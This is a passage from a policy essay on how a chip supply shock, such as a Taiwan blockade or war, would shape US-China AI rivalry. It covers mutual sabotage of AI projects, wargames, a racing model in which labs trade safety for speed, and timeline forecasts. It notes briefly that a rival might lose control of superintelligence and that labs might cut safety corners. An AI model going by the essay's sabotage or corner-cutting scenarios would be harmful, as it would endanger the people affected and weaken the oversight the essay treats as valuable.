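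Pham and Scholten connect this kind of decision to Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations, which holds that trade discourages war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. If a country depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them, its leaders may prefer to fight early. A chip embargo could change expectations in the same way, but the embargoed country would have much more time.

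The table compares an oil reserve that covers two years of normal use with a stock of chips that loses 3% a year. The last column shows how the chip stock would change relative to a rival's stock that still triples each year.

| Months without supply | Oil left | Chips still working | Chips relative to a growing rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 99% | 69% |
| 12 | 50% | 97% | 32% |
| 24 | 0% | 94% | 10% |

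The analogy with oil would be poor if every country stopped receiving chips. A government could wait a year and still have almost all the chips it started with, and its rival would have gained none.

The analogy works better if only one country loses its supply, because Japan also faced a relative decline. The United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme in 1940, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to shrink from about 70% of the American one in 1941 to about 30% by 1944. A country with a frozen stock of chips would fall behind a rival whose stock kept growing about four times as fast as Japan expected to fall behind.

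China has faced one-sided chip restrictions since 2022 without going to war over them. This is better evidence about chips than the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, but smuggling, rented chips and domestic production have kept China's stock growing, so it has never faced a complete embargo. Japan also had more to gain from conquest, because it could pump oil from captured wells, whereas a country that captured TSMC would probably get very few chips.

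### Threats of mutual sabotage

Some strategists think states will threaten each other's AI projects with or without a chip shortage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no major power will let a rival build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Other states would therefore sabotage a project that came too close, by secretly interfering with training runs or attacking data centers. If every state expects this, none will dare to try. This theory is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

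*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which the most extreme forms of sabotage include destroying a rival's chip supply chain. A hardware shock could therefore result from such a conflict as well as cause it.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain the most economically from cooperating, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding pre-emptive strikes or decisive new weapons to the model makes the rivalry less stable. This result is more pessimistic than that of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary.

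Mazarr thinks the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and neither would have a clear threshold for attacking. Each would watch the other's labs nervously, and a misjudgement could start a war. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

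IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to reach superintelligence. It also argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable another country's nuclear weapons, partly because their control systems can be kept disconnected from outside networks. A nuclear power that fell behind in AI might therefore have less reason to panic than the theory implies.

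In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer some of the critics by arguing that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance is self-defence. This is a good reason to expect states to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't establish when an attack would be justified.

A chip shock would change this balance in two opposing ways. First, it would give each side more warning by slowing progress towards superintelligence. In the two-year cut-off, intelligence agencies, like safety evaluators, would have two to four times as long to assess each advance, and states would have much less reason to attack based on a guess.

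But sabotage would do more lasting damage during a cut-off, because nobody could replace the lost chips without taking them from someone else. At the end of 2025, factories could have replaced all the chips at Anthropic's Indiana campus in about 10 days. If an attacker destroyed 10 of the 100 units on the first day of a cut-off, the world would lose 10% of its compute over the next two years, compared with less than 3% if deliveries had continued. A few successful attacks would therefore be worth more to the attacker, which weakens Mazarr's objection that there are too many targets. Such attacks are clearly possible, since drones damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in 2026.

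Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience as a way to deter conflict. Spare capacity in several places would help, but labs would have to set it aside before a shock, because they would be very reluctant to leave working chips idle once deliveries stopped.

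### What wargames about lost chips found

Martin and colleagues describe a RAND exercise that shows how few good options the United States might have. In the scenario, China demands unification, inspects all cargo entering or leaving Taiwan, and forbids the island to export advanced chips to the United States. Three teams, representing the executive branch, Congress and American industry, discuss how to respond to two versions of the crisis.

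In the first version, Taiwan agrees to unify with China, which gains over 90% of the world's most advanced chip production without a fight. Industry players wanted to keep buying from TSMC and worried more about ill-considered American restrictions than about TSMC's new owners. Government players wanted to act immediately, but all of their proposals would have taken years to reduce America's dependence.

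In the second version, Taiwan resists and its chip supply quickly disappears. The United States could abandon Taiwan, accept a possible depression while it built new factories, or go to war. Martin and colleagues estimate that replacing Taiwan's capacity would take the United States and its allies two to five years, even on optimistic assumptions. The players were surprised by how dependent they were. They suggested stockpiling and recycling chips, but this would probably not have worked.

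The organisers ruled out war and had no Chinese team, so the exercise can't show whether the two countries would have fought. It suggests that the peaceful options would quickly become very unattractive, which might make war more tempting. RAND completed the research in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the scenario involved damage to the whole economy rather than to AI in particular.

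An exercise by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) suggests that a blockade of Taiwan could stop its fabs without attacking them or blocking their exports. Cutting off nearly all of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas imports would halve its electricity capacity. Its leaders would eventually have to choose whether to power homes and hospitals or TSMC. If they closed the fabs themselves, China could deny having attacked the world's chip supply, which might make other countries slower to respond. The buildings would also survive, so production could restart fairly soon after a settlement.

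None of these exercises combined a loss of chips with a race towards AGI. The RAND and CNAS games predate the AI boom, and Predd and colleagues' more recent game left the chip supply intact. They are therefore little guide to what leaders would do if they expected AI to decide the rivalry and had just lost the hardware for it.

### The AI talks of 2026

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China took initial steps that could limit escalation. Both announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, in official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

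王智远 suggests that the near-boarding of the Chinese ship prompted the AI channel, because CNN published the story two days before the negotiators met in New York. The timing is weak evidence because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the United States was open to discussing shared risks. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported his comments in *Scoop* two days before CNN's story. Neither government has linked the ship to the channel.

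The U.S.-China AI incident channel might not help much in a chip crisis. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that its purpose was to give rapid warning of serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A fire at a chip factory would not obviously qualify. The two governments had not settled who would decide what counted as a serious threat, according to 王智远, and American negotiators had kept chip controls off the agenda. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

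Regular contact could still help officials check a rumour of sabotage before acting on it. The September talks went ahead even though American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models earlier that month, so the dialogue can survive at least some disputes over AI. A confrontation over Taiwan would strain it much more. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022, China suspended several military channels with the United States, and the two countries agreed to restore them only in November 2023.

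## Whether a shock would act as a pause or intensify racing

A two-year hardware cut-off would probably slow AI progress by a year or more, and many safety researchers want governments to slow it. But a shock could also intensify racing, with labs and states taking bigger risks to be first. Progress could slow while developers still cut corners to beat each other.

### How a shock compares with a deliberate pause

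*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes holding back superintelligence until developers can build it safely. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario the forecasting group recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the plan as an arms control deal that slows the race but lets research on aligning and controlling AI continue. The forecasters give the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

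Advocates of these proposals generally want a pause to cover every leading developer, let countries check on each other, give safety research time to catch up, and end only when some condition is met. A supply shock would achieve some of these aims unintentionally.

How many developers a pause covers matters because the least cautious one may decide the outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Plan A would include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. A Taiwan cut-off would affect nearly every lab outside China, including those whose governments would never sign an agreement, but Huawei could keep making chips. The cut-off also wouldn't restrict how labs used their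 existing chips, so a lab could still make its next training run several times larger by taking compute from other work.

Barnett describes a verification system in which governments ban training runs above a compute limit, move large clusters into monitored data centers and track new chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in data centers large enough for countries to declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. A cut-off would make chips easier to track because few new ones would be added to the stock, but rivals still wouldn't know what anyone was running on them.

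Barnett also thinks that governments would have to restrict some AI research for a pause to last more than a few months, because better algorithms let smaller clusters train dangerous models. A shock would not directly restrict research. If algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient during the two-year cut-off, as in the delay model with β at 1, a compute limit set on the first day would have to fall by a factor of 3.5 by the end to give the same protection.

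Safety researchers would get more time to study each new model, but nobody would have to give them chips. The shock would also end when factories restarted, whether or not safety research had made progress. A shock is therefore a poor substitute for a pause, though it might give governments time to negotiate one. Such negotiations seem plausible after an earthquake. After a war between the United States and China, Barnett expects that even basic diplomacy would be infeasible, and that each side might push harder for advanced AI in the hope of a decisive military advantage.

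### Whether progress would rebound when chips returned

Critics of a pause often warn about overhang, the unused potential that builds up during a slowdown and can be used quickly when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple possibilities. Labs might catch up with the old trend as soon as the restriction ended, or they might resume at the old rate and remain two years behind the trend after a two-year pause. AI Impacts thinks the result would fall between these two for limits on training, but that overhang clearly doesn't apply to measures that make compute more expensive.

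In the running example, if governments banned large training runs for two years but factories kept working, the stock would grow from 100 units to 900. When the ban ended, labs could use nine times as much compute as before, which would be worth about 11 months of normal progress even if algorithms had not improved. If algorithms had also kept improving at the usual rate, labs could make up nearly all the lost progress, except for what they would have learned by training larger models during the ban.

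After a supply cut, labs would still have 100 units. As the table shows, hardware would rebound quickly only if factories restarted at a much higher rate than before the cut. In every case, output is assumed to grow threefold a year after the restart.

| Two-year restriction | Stock when it ends | Stock a year later | Months behind the old trend a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban, factories keep running | 900 | 2,700 | 0 |
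| Cut-off, output restarts at the pre-shock rate | 100 | 300 | 24 |
| Cut-off, output restarts at 3 times that rate | 100 | 700 | 15 |
| Cut-off, output restarts at 9 times that rate | 100 | 1,900 | 4 |

The last row applies only if chipmakers expanded during the cut-off as fast as they would have without it. This is very unlikely if a war destroyed the fabs. It's more plausible if a trade dispute or one missing component stopped deliveries while companies kept building factories. Accelerator makers could also take logic capacity from phone makers when production resumed, but memory and packaging would probably still limit their output, because few other buyers have capacity of those kinds to give up.

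The AI boom began with an overhang of this kind. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch that capacity to AI. Much of that spare capacity is now gone. One analyst cited in the paper expected AI to use most of the world's DRAM production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Chipmakers would therefore find it harder to repeat that burst of growth after a cut-off.

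A blockade that stopped ships but not factories would be an exception. If Taiwan kept making chips at the trend rate for six months but couldn't export them, 73 units would pile up, and the world's stock would jump from 100 to 173 when the blockade ended. But the fabs might run short of electricity or materials well before then.

Other resources could accumulate while chips were scarce. Albergotti (2026) reports in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that labs were worried in the spring of 2026 about energy and data center leases as well as chips. During a cut-off, builders could catch up on power and buildings, which might save a few months of installation time once deliveries resumed. Labs could also collect more data. Saved money would help less, because labs bidding for the same limited supply of chips would mostly raise the price. The money would speed up the recovery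 only if somebody had spent it on new chip factories early enough.

Algorithms are the most likely source of a rebound. Labs would already be using most of what they discovered during the cut-off, so those discoveries would not cause a jump later. In the delay model, labs make about nine months of normal progress in the first year after deliveries resume. But some ideas might work only in larger models. If researchers had saved up ideas that made training another 3.5 times as efficient once models grew, labs would make about 15 months of normal progress in that year.

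AI that could do most research by itself would make a larger rebound possible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or staff if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate in September 2026 was 9% and rising. If the figure passed 15% during a cut-off, progress would already be accelerating when new chips arrived.

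Rebounds after a pause seem to be rare in the history of technology. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023). The closest match to a rebound was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Cars with jet engines then broke the record repeatedly for two years, but didn't quite reach the old trend. Heninger suggests that pauses drive away investors and talent, and that talent would take longer than investors to return.

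A commenter on Heninger's post cited the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample, because the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly after the treaties lapsed. Heninger replied that the data on fleet sizes were unreliable and that the war explained much of the growth. Another reader objected on AI Impacts' site that AI might differ from most technologies because compute would keep getting cheaper during a pause. That is a good objection in the case of a training ban, but a supply cut would make compute more expensive.

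### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects risk-taking. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

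Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if *e* is 1, a rival's success is worth no more to a team than a disaster. A larger µ gives skill more weight. A team can gain at most 1 point by abandoning safety, so the larger µ is, the less often that gain decides the race.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so it expects a payoff of about *s* − Δ if it does. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. The two are equal when:

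*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

This is as careful as the leader can be without tempting the second team to overtake. If Δ is larger than *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't even know that. The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

| Teams, enmity and weight of skill | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all |
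|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the model, risk falls when there are fewer teams, when they are less hostile, and when skill matters more. Its most surprising result is that risk rises when teams know more about capabilities, except in some cases where µ and *e* are low.

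Racing also leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends the model, and includes a formula that gives an expected payoff of 0.29 for each of two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities. If both could commit to complete safety, each team's expected payoff would be 0.5.

### How a shock would change the race

A shock that removed weaker rivals might not improve safety. Suppose three teams know that their capabilities are 2, 1.6 and 1, and *e* is 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so its safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the third team drops out, the risk is still 60%. If the second team drops out, the leader is 1 point ahead and can be completely safe. In the table, two teams are safer than five only because the top two of five random teams tend to be closer in capability than two random teams. A chip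 shortage that bankrupted start-ups but left OpenAI and Anthropic almost equally capable would therefore not make either more careful.

A shock that brings rivals closer together is worse. If it raised the second team's capability from 1.6 to 1.9, the risk would rise from 60% to 90%. Something similar could happen between countries if Taiwan's factories stopped and Huawei's kept running, because America's lead in compute would shrink. A war would presumably also increase enmity (*e*). With two teams that know each other's capabilities, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 23% to 42%.

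A worldwide cut-off could also make some precautions easier for a leader to take, because its lead would last longer. At the normal pace, a rival needs about two weeks to make up a 10% disadvantage in effective compute. In the delay model with β at 1, it would need about four weeks at the start of a cut-off and about two months a year into it. A leader could then spend a month testing a model with less fear that a rival would overtake it. But precautions that use a fixed share of compute, such as OpenAI's monitoring, would be as much of a burden as before.

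The effect of information is harder to judge. Rivals could estimate each other's compute more easily if nobody was adding chips, and in the model that knowledge increases risk. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that it makes public debate about the risks harder. Labs already know a good deal about their own capability, and in the table, learning about their rivals' capability too adds at most nine percentage points of risk. Sharing information would probably be worth that risk if it made an agreement possible.

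Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real labs, and the model has only one round and one winner. It's useful for seeing which changes make racing worse, but its percentages are not forecasts.

One experiment gives weak evidence about how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. Players advanced one step with a safe move or 1.5 steps with an unsafe one. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

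Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players were no safer when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Further analysis suggested that players took more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only just. Players also copied each other, and the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move. Setbacks hurt only the player who suffered them, so the game can't show how people treat risks to everyone.

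If labs behave like these players, a shock that hit only one lab could make it less careful, and its rivals might then become less careful too. A shock that hit all labs equally would be less likely to have this effect, because it would not put any lab further behind the others.

### Forecasts of a Taiwan war's effect on AI timelines

Estimates of how far a war over Taiwan would set back chipmaking range from under two years to more than a decade. In the most optimistic estimate, other chipmakers catch up with TSMC in about 20 months. Going that long without new chips would delay labs by about 14 months, according to the delay model. In the most pessimistic estimate, world chip production falls to its early-2000s level and stays there for perhaps 15 years, because the industry has to replace Taiwan's engineers and suppliers as well as its fabs.

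Some forecasters in between expect a delay of several years for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). They reason that Nvidia would have to adapt its chip designs and bid for Samsung's production lines, and Samsung would have to get out of commitments to other customers. Even then, the industry would need new fabs to serve everyone who had relied on TSMC, and investors might hesitate to pay for them while the war could still spread.

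Critics reply that Samsung and Intel are only a generation or two behind TSMC, and that TSMC's Arizona fab has started production since some of the gloomiest estimates appeared. These are good reasons to doubt a 15-year collapse, but weaker reasons to doubt a delay of a few years, since nearly all advanced packaging is still in Taiwan. AI companies would also have less to fall back on if they had booked Samsung's spare capacity before a war began.

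The chance of a war matters as much as the delay it would cause. Around the end of 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. If an invasion caused a delay of 15 months, a 22% chance would move the average forecast by only about three months, but a forecast that ignored the possibility would be off by the full 15 months if an invasion happened.

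Many AI forecasts leave out a war over Taiwan or treat it as a reaction to AI, although China could invade for reasons that have little to do with chips. Second Thoughts forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep leading and that progress will continue, but lists a disruption to Taiwan's chip industry as one of the few events that could prove this forecast wrong.

### Why it matters when a shock comes

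The effect of the same cut-off would depend heavily on how close labs were to automating their own research. In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, from which they calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

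Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods extend trends from a recent period when labs were adding chips quickly. A cut-off in chip supply would therefore make the dates later, but only if it came early enough.

The table shows the length of the delay in the delay model when β is 1. It assumes that chips already in the pipeline keep deliveries normal for three months after Taiwan's factories stop, and that no chips arrive for the next 24 months.

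| Months to the milestone at the normal pace when factories stop | Months it would take | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 11 | 5 |
| 9 | 24 | 15 |
| 12 | 31 | 19 |

A shock in early 2027 could fall in any of these rows, so a few months' difference in timing could determine whether it delayed the milestone by more than a year or not at all. The model also leaves out what a lab might do if it thought it was close to the milestone. Concentrating compute on one large training run could produce about eight months' worth of normal progress. A lab that was nine months away might try this even if safety work suffered, especially if it expected a rival to do the same.

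If labs already had automated researchers running on their installed chips when the shock came, progress might continue with little delay or slow sharply, depending on how well AI labour can replace experiments. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence about a year after their November 2026 forecast if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. The lab or country with the most chips would have a large advantage, and its rivals couldn't catch up by buying more. That would give them a much stronger motive for theft or sabotage than they have now.

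Lifland and colleagues don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they are right, a shock before the milestone would be much more useful to safety researchers than one after it. But it would give those researchers less than the ten years that Plan A is meant to provide.

These forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the expected date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 he gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues published their November update in a hurry and warn that it may contain modelling errors. If the milestone is several years away, a two-year cut-off starting now would delay it by up to about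 two years and give governments more time to respond.

### Conditions that favour a pause or a race

Some of the conditions below can favor a pause while others favor racing, even in the same shock. A war over Taiwan, for example, could slow most of the world's labs but destroy the trust that governments would need for an agreement.

| Condition | Pushes towards a pause | Pushes towards racing |
|---|---|---|
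| Length | Deliveries stop for a year or more, well after the pipeline is empty | The cut-off lasts long enough for a rival with its own factories to draw level |
| Breadth | All leading labs and countries lose new chips | Only one lab or country loses them, or the top two end up closer together |
| Cause | An earthquake or an accident that nobody blames on a rival | A war, an embargo or suspected sabotage |
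| Timing | AI able to replace top researchers is still a year or more away | A lab thinks one last push will get it there, or such AI already exists |
| State of trust | Governments are talking and can check each other's chips | Governments have suspended talks and run secret projects |
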